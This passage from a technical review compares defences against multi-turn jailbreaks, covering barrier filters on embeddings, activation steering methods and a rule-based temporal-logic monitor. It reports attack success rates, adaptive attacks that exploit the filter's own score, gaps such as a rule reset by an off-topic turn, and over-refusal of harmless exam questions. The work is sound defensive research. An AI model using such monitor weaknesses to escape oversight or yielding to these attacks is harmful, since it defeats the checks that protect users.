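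In turn 6 the attacker asks for a plan for a heist. Without the filter, the chatbot writes one and the judge gives it a 5. With the filter, the message has an h of 0.0002 and is blocked. The attacker then asks for an example of a film scene in which the characters succeed. The filter lets this message through, with an h of −0.0009, and the judge gives the reply a 3.

h can range from −1 to 1, so a difference of 0.0011 between a blocked message and an accepted one is tiny. The filter's strict setting, η = 0.001, would have blocked the accepted message too. The turn 3 question about film characters is on the strict boundary, to the four decimal places given.

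The conversation had also left the safe set before the filter intervened. A plausible message with a positive h was available after turn 5, so φ was positive in that state. The filter had allowed every message leading there because each had a negative h when it arrived.

In two other conversations from the paper, one about smuggling and one about a laboratory leak, h became positive one turn before the reply that the judge scored 5. The replies in those earlier turns scored 4 and 3, both of which count as safe. An operator could see these positive values as useful early warnings or as false alarms.

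The training may explain why so many values lie close to zero. The one-turn-ahead penalty disappears once h is negative, so it does not train the network to move safe messages further from the boundary.

### Attack success and its price

For the main tests, Hu and colleagues took 200 harmful goals from HarmBench, a standard collection, and ran three families of multi-turn attack: ActorAttack, Crescendo and Opposite-day. By default, the attackers could send at most eight messages per conversation. GPT-4o judged whether each attack had succeeded, but it had also labelled the training data, so the tests partly measure how closely the filter matches GPT-4o's judgments.

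The results for GPT-4o as the guarded model depend heavily on the threshold. The last two rows of the table show measures of usefulness. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and MTBench grades answers in short conversations from 1 to 10.

| GPT-4o | No filter | η = 0 | η = 0.0001 | η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack success rate | 0.600 | 0.210 | 0.190 | 0.035 |
| Crescendo success rate | 0.565 | 0.485 | 0.480 | 0.260 |
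| Opposite-day success rate | 0.725 | 0.645 | 0.680 | 0.325 |
| MTBench (1 to 10) | 9.35 | 9.23 | 9.19 | 8.77 |
| MMLU (% correct) | 87.0 | 85.1 | 84.1 | 62.7 |

At the strict threshold, ActorAttack succeeded on 7 of the 200 goals, down from 120. Crescendo still succeeded on 52 and Opposite-day on 65. Each success means h was too low for a message that drew a harmful reply, so the certificate's conditions didn't hold for the real system. At a threshold of zero, the filter did little against Crescendo and Opposite-day.

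The drawback of the strict threshold is clearest in the exam results, where Llama-3-8B's MMLU score fell from 66.00 to 46.65. Hu and colleagues counted every blocked question as a wrong answer, so the drop measures false alarms rather than a loss of knowledge. GPT-4o lost 28 per cent of the answers it would otherwise have got right, and Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, lost 29 per cent. The shares for GPT-3.5-turbo, o1 and Phi-4 also lie between 28 and 30 per cent, presumably because the filter reads only the questions, which are the same for every model.

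Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to general-knowledge questions without context, which the filter wasn't trained on. On Llama-3-8B, raising η from 0 to 0.001 lowered the MMLU score from 63.76 to 46.65, so about a quarter of the questions the model could answer had an h within 0.001 of the boundary at zero. They recommend η = 0.0005 as a compromise. At that setting, ActorAttack's success rate on Llama-3-8B was 0.055, compared with 0.425 without the filter, and the MMLU score would be between 56 and 60.

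XSTest, a standard over-refusal test made up of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, would not have detected most of this. At the strict threshold, the refusal rate on it rose only from 0.4 to 2.6 per cent for GPT-4o and from 7.8 to 9.6 per cent for Llama-3-8B. The filter was trained on conversations about dangerous subjects, so it may be better at classifying prompts like those in XSTest than at recognising an ordinary exam question.

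Retraining the guarded model is an alternative to filtering. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the same attack questions, with refusals in place of the harmful replies. The attack success rate fell from 0.425 to 0.070 for ActorAttack and from 0.450 to 0.265 for Crescendo, but rose from 0.405 to 0.440 for Opposite-day. The fine-tuned model scored 63.34 on MMLU. With the filter at a threshold of zero, the MMLU score was similar, and the attack success rate was higher than with fine-tuning for ActorAttack (0.120) and Crescendo (0.360) but lower for Opposite-day (0.310). At the strict threshold, the filter beat fine-tuning on all three attacks, but the MMLU score was about 17 points lower than with fine-tuning.

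One result supports looking ahead. On GPT-3.5-turbo with a threshold of zero, adding the one-turn-ahead penalty to training reduced the success rate of ActorAttack from 0.385 to 0.135 and that of Crescendo from 0.555 to 0.430. Refusals on XSTest also fell, from 13.0 to 7.8 per cent, so the penalty didn't simply make the filter stricter. This shows that the penalty helps h to recognise attacks, but it doesn't show that the resulting set is invariant.

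Newer models have now replaced all of those tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Hu and colleagues added in late 2025. On GPT-5, the filter reduced the three attack success rates from between 0.325 and 0.355 to between 0.040 and 0.150, while refusals on XSTest rose from 5.2 to 12.2 per cent. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it reduced ActorAttack's success rate from 0.540 to 0.110 but Crescendo's only from 0.370 to 0.300. The filter helped these models even though it was trained on replies from GPT-3.5-turbo, which was released years earlier.

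### New attacks and a new encoder

To test whether the safe set held against attacks outside its training data, Hu and colleagues trained a version of the filter without any ActorAttack or Opposite-day conversations and tested it on both. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate fell from 0.425 to 0.175 for ActorAttack and from 0.405 to 0.150 for Opposite-day. Fine-tuning with the same attacks left out gave 0.180 and 0.210. What the filter learned carried over to attacks it had not seen, at least between attack methods that pursue similar goals.

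They also ran an adaptive test in which the attacker could consult h. For each turn of a Crescendo attack, the attacker drew three candidate messages and sent the one with the highest h, which the filter scored as most dangerous. With the filter's threshold at zero, the success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo barely changed, from 0.430 to 0.435. Choosing the highest h matches the worst case in the theorem, but the worst case for a filter is a message with a low h that still draws a harmful reply, and the test doesn't search for one.

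Changing the encoder moved the boundary considerably. Hu and colleagues replaced the default encoder with a smaller one, all-distilroberta-v1, and retrained the networks on the same conversations and labels. With Llama-3-8B and a threshold of zero, the attack success rate fell from 0.310 to 0.115 for Opposite-day and from 0.360 to 0.270 for Crescendo, but rose from 0.120 to 0.135 for ActorAttack. The MMLU score fell from 64.52 to 55.58.

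Both versions used the same conversations and the same definition of failure, but many messages moved into or out of the learned safe set. The result therefore depends on the choice of encoder, whereas a car's safe set would not change if an engineer measured the distance to the wall in feet instead of metres. The learned set is at best an approximation to a safe set of conversations, and nobody has bounded its error.

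### A rerun by another group

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) contains the most informative outside test of the barrier filter, which it compares with its own defence and others. That defence, also called TRACE, is a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that writes a short assessment before every reply. It lists any signs of manipulation in the conversation so far, then rates how plausible a harmless and a hostile reading of the user's intent are, each from 1 to 10. From this it derives a risk score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 leads to a normal answer, 3 to a cautious one and 4 or 5 to a refusal. The user sees only the reply.

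Miah and colleagues trained the model on about 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 that were harmless but touched on sensitive subjects. They tested it and six other defences against seven attack methods, using 120 harmful goals kept out of the training data. STAIR, another model trained to reason about safety before answering, was the strongest of the other six. The table gives the percentage of goals on which each attack succeeded. The last row gives the percentage of harmless prompts from the PHTest collection that each system answered in full.

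| Attack | No defence | Barrier filter | STAIR | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 45.0 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 60.0 | 10.0 | 14.2 |
| AMA | 48.3 | 31.7 | 20.0 | 19.2 |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3 | 87.4 | 42.5 | 21.7 |
| FITD | 80.8 | 74.2 | 24.2 | 20.0 |
| ICON | 86.7 | 7.5 | 69.2 | 1.7 |
| X-Teaming | 90.8 | 85.8 | 44.2 | 20.8 |
| *Average* | 74.9 | 50.6 | 31.4 | 14.5 |
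| *Harmless prompts answered* | 93.2 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 93.0 |

Miah and colleagues used the released filter with a threshold of zero, so the fair comparison is with Hu and colleagues' results at that threshold. The results agree well on the two attacks that both groups tested. Hu and colleagues found that the filter prevented 72 per cent of successful ActorAttacks and 20 per cent of successful Crescendo attacks on Llama-3-8B. When Miah and colleagues reran the test on a slightly newer Llama model, the filter prevented 83 and 19 per cent.

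The filter's training data included ActorAttack and Crescendo but none of the other five methods. Against three of those, Chain-of-Attacks, FITD and X-Teaming, it prevented between 5 and 11 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Miah and colleagues estimate that the filter raised an attacker's cost per success by only 10 to 20 per cent for these methods. Inclusion in the training data doesn't explain the pattern, since the filter stopped almost all ICON attacks but few Crescendo attacks, even though it was trained only on the latter. Success rates alone don't show whether a filter stopped an attack because it detected the danger or because it happened to block that style of message.

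The example command in the project's code repository, HanjiangHu's *NBF-LLM*, uses the strict threshold, which would probably have stopped more attacks. But even at a threshold of zero, the filter reduced the share of harmless PHTest prompts that were answered from 93.2 to 82.5 per cent, and a stricter setting would have reduced it further. The released predictor also has wider layers than the one the paper describes (512 units instead of 32), so the rerun may not have tested exactly the same network.

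TRACE had an advantage in this comparison because its training data included five of the seven attack methods. It still did much better than the barrier filter on the other two, AMA and FITD. TRACE uses no barrier or other explicit safe set. Like the exchange classifiers, it rereads the whole conversation, including the model's own replies, at every turn. This takes about 250 extra tokens of reasoning per turn in ordinary conversations and about 520 under attack.

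However, the difference in results can't be attributed to the embeddings alone, because Miah and colleagues trained the model both to assess conversations and to give safer answers, while the barrier filter left the model unchanged and could only block messages. A better-controlled test would train Hu and colleagues' predictor on TRACE's conversations, or give it the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages, and keep everything else the same.

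## Attack experiments with a model's internal activations as the state

Hu and colleagues' state leaves out everything the chatbot has written, but a language model computes its internal activations from the whole conversation, including its own replies and any messages from tools.

Because the full record of activations grows with every token, most researchers keep only one layer's activations at the latest token. These are 1,536 numbers in Qwen2-1.5B and 4,096 in Llama-2-7B. Later tokens also depend on the omitted activations, so the transition condition for a sound abstraction holds only approximately.

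### Flat boundaries

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, enclose the safe set with flat boundaries. Their method, SaP (short for Safety Polytope), uses a small network to convert the activations h into a longer list f, in which most numbers are zero. The safe set then consists of the states that meet K conditions:

φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for k = 1, …, K

Each condition divides the space with a plane and allows only one side. The region on the allowed side of all the planes is a polytope, a shape with flat faces.

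SaP learns the planes from texts labelled safe or unsafe, using the activations at each text's last token. Training penalises a safe text for every plane that it crosses or comes too close to. An unsafe text only has to cross one plane, which the method assigns to it. While the model writes, SaP checks the state before each new token. If the state is outside the polytope, SaP looks for the smallest change that brings it back:

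minimise ‖h′ − h‖₁ subject to φₖ · f(h′) ≤ ξₖ for every k

The model then continues from h′. SaP doesn't predict later states, so its polytope marks the states that look harmless now, not those from which the model can stay safe.

The flat shape comes from a theorem about decision-making under constraints. If several ways of behaving are each safe on average, any mixture of them is safe too. Chen and colleagues apply this shape to individual states, which assumes that every point between two safe points is also safe. They offer the theorem as motivation, not as proof that text has this property.

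They tested SaP with nine attack methods from HarmBench, and Tran and colleagues later repeated the comparison for their own paper. The table gives the average percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Original test, no defence | Original test, SaP | Repeat, no defence | Repeat, SaP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 12.9 | 0.3 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8 | 3.3 | 51.2 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6 | 11.8 | 23.9 | 5.4 |

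Chen and colleagues originally trained SaP on the three most effective attack methods for each model. Tran and colleagues trained it on all nine but tested it only on harmful goals that were absent from the training data. Tran and colleagues attribute the differences in results to this stricter split. That could explain why SaP's benefit disappeared on Llama-2-7B, but not why SaP did better on Qwen2-1.5B.

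Another of the original experiments suggests that the polytope excludes a lot of harmless text. When Chen and colleagues had Ministral-8B refuse every request that the polytope classified as unsafe, its MMLU score fell from 63.4 to 28.5. The polytope must have excluded more than half of the exam questions that the model would have answered correctly. When they used steering instead of refusal, the score was 63.3, presumably because the corrections were too small to change the answers. But under many attacks, steering made Ministral-8B's replies incoherent, and an incoherent reply would normally count as a failed attack.

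Chen and colleagues gave SaP no categories of harm, but its planes partly specialised. One reacted most strongly to text about kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) trained separate planes for each of 14 categories. They also replaced SaP's small network with a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild the activations from a few active features. With the autoencoder, two planes worked best in 12 categories on Qwen3.5-9B, with accuracies between 95 and 99 per cent. On Qwen2-1.5B, two planes worked best in ten categories, but accuracy on child abuse was 83 per cent, against 93 per cent with five planes and no autoencoder.

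Uehara and colleagues also tried cones instead of planes. With a tip a, an axis φ of length one and an opening angle θ, a state is unsafe if

(f − a) · φ − ‖f − a‖ cos θ > 0

A state is inside the cone, and so unsafe, if the line from the tip to the state makes an angle of less than θ with the axis. When θ is 90 degrees, the cone's boundary is a plane. When θ is smaller, every point between two unsafe points is also unsafe, but the safe region need not have this property, whereas SaP assumes the reverse. On Qwen3.5-9B, cones and planes both averaged about 97 per cent, so the test couldn't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

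Classification accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a boundary works for steering. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, an ordinary neural network classified texts more accurately than the polytope (97.3 against 91.2 per cent) but was a weaker defence. A classifier only has to be right about activations that real texts produce, but steering can move the model to activations that no training text produced. Uehara and colleagues tested only classification, so we do not know how well their two planes would withstand an attack.

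### Where the reply is heading

BRT-Align, the method in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, looks ahead within a reply. It starts from a classifier for offensive language that other researchers trained on tweets. If c is the classifier's probability that the text so far is offensive, the current margin at state z is

ℓ(z) = 0.5 − c

A neural network then learns the lowest margin that the reply will reach from each state:

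V(zₜ) = (1 − γ) ℓ(zₜ) + γ min { ℓ(zₜ), V(zₜ₊₁) }

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the margins at the last four tokens of a reply are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1. With γ = 1, V is −0.1 at all four tokens, so the alarm sounds at the first token. With γ = 0.9, V is about 0.01, −0.03, −0.07 and −0.1, so the alarm sounds one token later.

The states with V ≤ 0 form what control engineers call a *backward-reachable tube*, which normally contains the states from which no command can prevent failure. The network in BRT-Align instead learns which states lead to failure if nobody intervenes. Its safe set is therefore smaller than the largest possible one, since it excludes states from which steering or a refusal could still prevent the offensive text.

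When V falls below a threshold, BRT-Align tries random changes to the activations, up to a maximum size, and keeps the one with the highest V. A positive V after the change means the rest of the reply should be inoffensive without further changes. But the network was trained on unaltered activations, so its estimates of V are less reliable for altered ones.

On Llama-2-7B, BRT-Align correctly classified 98 per cent of offensive completions and 75 per cent of harmless ones. In the same test, SaP flagged every offensive completion but also more than 99 per cent of the harmless ones. Even BRT-Align's false alarms would be a problem in practice. If 14 per cent of completions were offensive, as in one of its test sets, only about 39 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

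The warnings came 7 to 10 tokens early on average, or about half a sentence. Steering then made between 54 and 85 per cent of the otherwise offensive replies inoffensive, depending on the model. The steered replies were not always sensible, and one from Llama-2-7B asks how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". Inoffensive replies can also still be harmful, since a politely worded recipe for poison would stay inside this safe set.

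### Curved boundaries

BarrierSteer, Tran and colleagues' method, replaces planes with neural networks b₁, …, b_K, whose boundaries can curve. Each network assigns a number to the activations, and the learned safe set contains the states where all the numbers are zero or more. For training, every token gets the label of its whole reply. Training penalises each negative number assigned to a state labelled safe. For a state labelled unsafe, it applies a penalty unless at least one number is below −ε, where ε is a small margin.

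With a single barrier b, the filter starts from the change in the activations since the previous token, u₀ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁. If b(hₜ) is negative, it looks for the u closest to u₀ that satisfies the barrier condition

∇b(hₜ) · u + α b(hₜ) ≥ 0

and replaces hₜ with hₜ₋₁ + u. The gradient ∇b is the direction in which b rises fastest, and α sets the strength of the steering. If u₀ misses the condition by an amount s, the solution is

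u = u₀ + s ∇b / ‖∇b‖²

For example, suppose the latest token lowered b from −0.3 to −0.5, and α is 0.1. The condition requires b to rise by at least 0.05, but it fell by 0.2, so s is 0.25. If b is roughly linear nearby, the correction raises b to about −0.25, which is still outside the safe set.

This formula is fast because it needs no search. On Qwen2-1.5B, one set of test replies took 35 seconds without a defence, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with SaP.

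### A controller that can move anything

Tran and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a state in the safe set stays there, and a state outside it moves towards it. The proof assumes that the controller can move the activations freely (dh/dt = u), which makes the barrier condition very easy to satisfy. Let b be any smooth function. Wherever its gradient isn't zero, the controller can choose u = c∇b, and b then changes at the rate

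∇b · u = c ‖∇b‖²

By raising c, the controller can make this rate as large as it likes, so it can always meet the condition.

A car shows how unusual this is. The distance to the wall, d, is not a valid barrier function for a car, because just in front of the wall at 30 m/s, d falls by 30 metres a second even under full braking. That is why the car's barrier function also subtracts the braking distance. If the driver could instead pick up the car and put it down elsewhere, d would be a valid barrier function, and so would almost anything else. (Singh and colleagues' barrier Lyapunov filter has a slightly harder task than BarrierSteer, because attention has to carry its push from one token to another.)

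Invariance is therefore nearly automatic under these assumptions, and the method's value depends on whether the learned region matches safe text. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that "Latent safety is not identical to semantic safety". The filter corrects one layer in the middle of the model, and they point out that later layers and the choice of the next token can still produce unsafe text. They don't claim to guarantee that the text is safe.

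The equation also leaves out how the model produces its next state. The proof implies that a violation shrinks by a factor of e^(−α) at each step. With α = 0.01, the violation could take 69 tokens to halve, long enough for several harmful sentences. Even that rate would continue from token to token only if each state started where the last correction ended, but the model computes fresh activations from the new token and its stored record. Tran and colleagues use the equation only as a local approximation and check the barrier again at each token.

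At the bank, the activations are a better basis for Rule A than the embeddings of the caller's messages, because the model's input also includes the confirmation from the bank's system. But suppose the bank trains a barrier whose safe set contains the activations of verified conversations and excludes disclosures to unverified callers. When an unverified caller asks for the balance, the filter can satisfy the barrier by moving the activations into the verified region. The assistant might then read out the balance although the caller is still unverified. For Rule B, the remark about Maria's phone in turn 5 changes the activations, and a barrier trained on conversations with impostors might steer the reply in turn 6 towards declining the transfer. The barrier would still misclassify some honest customers, and ordinary software that blocks the transfer would be more dependable than changing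 the model's activations.

### Results under attack

Tran and colleagues checked whether the learned region matches safe text by training BarrierSteer on 320 harmful goals from HarmBench and testing it on 80 others. Training and testing used the same nine attack methods. The test added a tenth, an adaptive attack that searched for weaknesses while the defence was running. All figures in the table are percentages, and each arrow goes from the undefended model's result to the defended model's.

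| Model | Nine known attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 |

The barrier clearly works for new goals when the attack method is familiar. Against the adaptive attack, its performance ranges from excellent on Llama-2-7B to poor on Gemma-2-9B, where the attack succeeded 53 per cent of the time. The Gemma figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 23 points between runs. It is also the best result from seven steering strengths, and at the other six the attack succeeded 64 to 73 per cent of the time. The paper says its main comparison uses a strength of α = 0.01, but the results for every model except Qwen2-1.5B match those it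 lists elsewhere for α = 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73 per cent of the time on Gemma, slightly more often than with no defence.

On Qwen2-1.5B, the score on GSM8K, a test of school-level math word problems, fell from 24.94 to 12.95. The barrier is probably not the cause, because the score was 13.03 with steering a tenth as strong, and SaP and two simpler ways of editing the same layer also scored between 12.4 and 13.2. Something common to all these methods, perhaps the way the researchers implemented them, seems to interfere with arithmetic in this small model.

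The side effects of stronger steering are easier to attribute. At α = 1, the adaptive attack succeeded on Qwen2-1.5B only 3 per cent of the time, but the model refused 77 per cent of harmless XSTest prompts and its MMLU score fell from 55.7 to 37.8.

Tran and colleagues also checked whether the barrier's benefit comes only from detecting danger. On Gemma, they used it to trigger two standard fixed-direction corrections. The known attacks then succeeded 12.5 and 18.2 per cent of the time, compared with zero for BarrierSteer. The direction in which b rises therefore contains useful information, at least for attacks similar to those in training.

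### One barrier for many harms

In another experiment, Tran and colleagues trained a separate barrier on Qwen2-1.5B for each of 14 categories of harm, such as copyright violations, cyberattacks and hate speech. They combined the barriers with a formula that approximates the lowest of them:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σₖ exp(−κ bₖ(h))

Without a defence, 22.77 per cent of replies to test prompts from all 14 categories were harmful. The combined barrier reduced this rate to 0.86 per cent. A single barrier, applied to prompts from every category, reduced it to between 3.0 and 6.6 per cent.

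One likely reason a barrier trained on copyright also prevents hate speech is the training data. All the prompts in this experiment were harmful, so most of the safe replies were probably refusals and most of the unsafe ones were compliant answers. A network can separate the two by detecting refusal, which probably produces similar activations whatever the request is about. Another possible reason is that the push suppresses many harmless replies along with the harmful ones. The experiment used α = 1, the setting at which Qwen2-1.5B refused most of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Tran and colleagues report no over-refusal or exam scores for the category barriers, so their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

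The same uncertainty affects the combined figure, because the formula adds to the steering strength. If all 14 barriers equal zero, B is −(ln 14)/κ, which is −0.03 at κ = 100 but −264 at the κ = 0.01 used in the experiment. At that setting, the filter responds to a state on the boundary as if it were deep in unsafe territory. With κ = 50, where B is close to the lowest barrier, 7.6 per cent of replies were harmful, worse than the 4.7 per cent average for a single barrier. In a separate test on Gemma, lowering κ from 100 to 1 cut the MMLU score from 71.0 to 44.3.

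Strength is only part of the explanation. When Tran and colleagues dropped the formula and imposed all 14 conditions separately, only 1.8 per cent of replies were harmful. Curved boundaries also helped. When they replaced each network with a single plane, 2.9 per cent of replies were harmful under the combined formula and 8.9 per cent with separate conditions.

### From tokens to turns

In all these experiments, each time step is one token within a single reply, and the tests of SaP, BRT-Align and BarrierSteer use single prompts. A filter for conversations must also handle what happens between replies. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that earlier turns can move a model across its refusal boundary even if it reliably refuses isolated requests.

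*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of activations across turns. The researchers had three models answer questions in the roles of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a demon. They used the direction from the average character's activations to the model's usual activations as an axis that measures how much the model is behaving like an ordinary assistant. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, although nobody was attacking them.

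The position of a model's reply on the axis partly predicts whether its next reply will be harmful. Lu and colleagues asked a model to play a character in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. But an angel and a demon were about equally far from that end, and the demon led to more harmful replies, so distance from the assistant end is only a rough sign of danger.

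Their remedy, *activation capping*, amounts to a safe set with a single plane. If v is the axis and τ the lowest value allowed along it, the filter changes the activations to

h − v · min { h · v − τ, 0 }

This leaves states above τ unchanged and moves the others up to it. On Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, it cut harmful replies to persona-based attacks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on four standard tests. The plane depends only on the difference between playing a character and being an assistant, not on labels of harmful text.

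They found that the embedding of the latest user message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on the model's previous position. A car can't change its speed from 10 to 30 m/s instantly, so its present speed limits its speed a moment later. Activations seem to have much less of this inertia, which makes later turns harder to predict, and a large margin in one turn may offer little protection against the next message.

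Correcting every turn may get around this problem. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, instructed Llama-3.3-70B to deceive its users or dismiss their feelings, and steered its activations to counteract those instructions. Two of their methods change a token's activations only if those activations fall on the wrong side of a learned plane. These methods restored honesty over 5 turns and compassion over 10, and the text stayed coherent. A method that pushed every token equally caused more repetition, and in the compassion test its text became less coherent over the 10 turns. But the user in these conversations was another copy of the model, not an attacker trying to defeat the steering.

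The boundary again put some harmless text on the wrong side. On Llama, activations for neutral prompts fell near or below the plane for honesty, which caused one of the selective methods to make the model less capable. Herbster and colleagues note that nearly all earlier evaluations of steering used single-turn prompts.

A filter that steers for many turns also changes the state it works with later, because the altered activations can remain in the model's stored record. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested this over 20 turns on Qwen3-8B, using ordinary topics instead of harms. It reports that with one common method, the share of replies that were both fluent and on topic fell from 36 to 10 per cent because the model began repeating itself. With the paper's own method, the share fell only from 93 to 80 per cent.

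Training on longer conversations seems to help. The steering method in *DIAL* (2026), trained only on single replies, scored 0.75 overall by the tenth turn. A version whose training also included earlier turns never scored below 1.33. BarrierSteer learned its boundary from replies to single prompts, and Tran and colleagues leave tests over several turns to future work.

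## Monitoring studies: logical propositions as the state

The learned boundaries around embeddings and activations are surfaces in spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so nobody can tell by inspecting them which conversations they allow. Some designers instead write the boundary by hand. They describe each turn with a short list of *atomic propositions*, yes-or-no facts such as "the user asks for step-by-step instructions", and use temporal logic to state which sequences of facts are forbidden. A program can then monitor a conversation and raise an alarm when a forbidden sequence is complete.

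### Fifteen facts about a turn

SpecGuard, the rule-based monitor by Li and colleagues, applies this idea to ordinary conversation. It uses 15 propositions.

| What they describe | Propositions |
|---|---|
| The user's message | Pursues a harmful objective; asks for actionable steps; uses an evasion tactic such as role play or encoding; asks to continue; makes the request more specific or committed; refers to an earlier objective |
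| The assistant's reply | Has substantive content; gives procedural detail; names a specific method; enables action, for example with a workaround; contains harmful content tailored to a target; helps partially; effectively refuses |
| The conversation so far | Concerns a harmful objective; an earlier turn established the objective |

None of the 15 propositions amounts to "this reply is unsafe". Li and colleagues exclude such propositions because a rule built on one would only repeat the output of the classifier that produced it.

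The program collects evidence with 52 handwritten text matchers and no neural network. Each matcher looks for one kind of clue, such as a numbered list, a quantity with a unit, a request for a method or a phrase of refusal. Six more matchers connect a request to an objective from an earlier turn. A single clue is rarely enough. To record that a reply gives detailed assistance, the program must find words from a harmful subject area, signs of a procedure, and a parameter or piece of code, all within a few neighbouring sentences. The request must also state a harmful objective or refer to one of the same kind that is still active, and the reply must not be an effective refusal.

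### Ten rules, ten small machines

Four of SpecGuard's rules concern a single turn, and six concern two consecutive turns. Most of them use the term *detailed help*, which means a reply that has substantive content, contains at least one of four kinds of detail (a procedure, a specific method, something that enables action, or tailored harmful content), and isn't an effective refusal.

| Rule | Forbidden in one turn, or first half of the pattern | Second half, in the next turn |
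|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmful objective and request for steps, answered with a procedure | |
| 2 | Harmful context, answered with a specific method | |
| 3 | Harmful objective and request for steps, answered with enabling or tailored content | |
| 4 | Harmful objective and evasion tactic, answered with detailed help | |
| 5 | User pursues a harmful objective | User asks to continue and gets detailed help |
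| 6 | User pursues a harmful objective | User escalates and gets detailed help |
| 7 | Assistant refuses | User asks to continue or refers to the objective, and gets detailed help |
| 8 | Assistant helps partially | User continues or escalates, and gets detailed help |
| 9 | An earlier objective is on record | User continues or refers to it, and gets detailed help |
| 10 | Detailed help in a harmful context | The same again |

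In temporal logic, the pattern that rule 5 forbids is

F ( objective ∧ X ( continuation ∧ detailed help ) )

where F means "at some turn" and X means "at the next turn". A compiler turns each rule into an *automaton*, a simple machine that is always in one of a few states. The automaton for rule 5 has three, which we can call waiting, pending and violated.

Suppose a man writes that he wants to get into his ex-wife's email account, and the assistant refuses. His message pursues a harmful objective, so the automaton moves from waiting to pending. In turn 2 he asks about the weather, and the automaton returns to waiting. In turn 3 he brings up the account again, the assistant refuses again, and the automaton returns to pending. In turn 4 he asks the assistant to carry on from there, and the assistant drafts a list of steps. This completes the pattern, so the automaton moves to violated, a state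 it can never leave.

In live use, SpecGuard holds each draft reply while it runs the next step on a copy of the automata. If no automaton reaches the violated state, it releases the reply. Otherwise it withholds the draft, and the operator decides whether to block it, replace it or pass it to a human reviewer. Each alarm lists the rule, turns and phrases that caused it, so an auditor can check how it arose.

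Rule 5 was reset by the question about the weather, so it would be easy to evade on its own. Rule 9 can cover such gaps because the matchers can store an earlier objective across several turns.

### Counting the safe states

The four single-turn automata have two states each and the other six have three, so together they have

2⁴ × 3⁶ = 11,664

combinations of states. If no automaton is in its violated state, each single-turn automaton has one possible state left and each of the others has two, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Most of these can't occur. Rules 5 and 6 become pending on the same fact, so they are always pending together. Rules 7 and 10 are never pending together, because one requires a refusal in the last turn and the other excludes it. At most 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations remain, about as many as a designer could list on a page.

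All of them belong to the safe set. Only a reply that isn't an effective refusal can complete a rule's pattern, so refusing keeps all ten automata out of the violated state, whatever the user has written. The monitor therefore doesn't need to look ahead, as is true of any filter that can always refuse without harm.

So designers can specify the full safe set of a conversation in advance, relative to the propositions. But the state includes the matchers' record of earlier objectives as well as the automata, and this record affects which propositions the matchers find in the next turn. Two conversations whose automata are in the same states can therefore develop differently if their records differ.

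### Results on recorded conversations

Li and colleagues ran SpecGuard on 10,075 recorded conversations (48,933 turns) from SafeMTData and the Chinese and English parts of SafeDialBench. The two SafeDialBench sets together contain more than the original collection's 4,053 conversations, so some of the same attacks may appear with replies from different models. They also ran four guard models on the same conversations and compared the results by F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

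| Collection | Best guard model, F1 | SpecGuard, single-turn rules only, F1 | SpecGuard, all ten rules, F1 | Labelled conversations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 0.759 | 0.975 | 0.981 | 98.4% | 2.8% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 0.652 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 96.9% | 10.7% |
| SafeMTData | 0.717 | 0.877 | 0.939 | 90.7% | 3.6% |

The scores didn't fall in conversations of five or more turns. On the English set, SpecGuard took about 14 milliseconds per turn on an ordinary Apple processor.

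The six cross-turn rules caught 381 more conversations across the three collections, with only 20 more false alarms. But the single-turn rules alone already beat every guard model by a wide margin, so most of SpecGuard's lead comes from its propositions and a smaller part from rules about the order of events. Order hardly mattered on the Chinese set, where the cross-turn rules added only 25 of the 1,981 violations.

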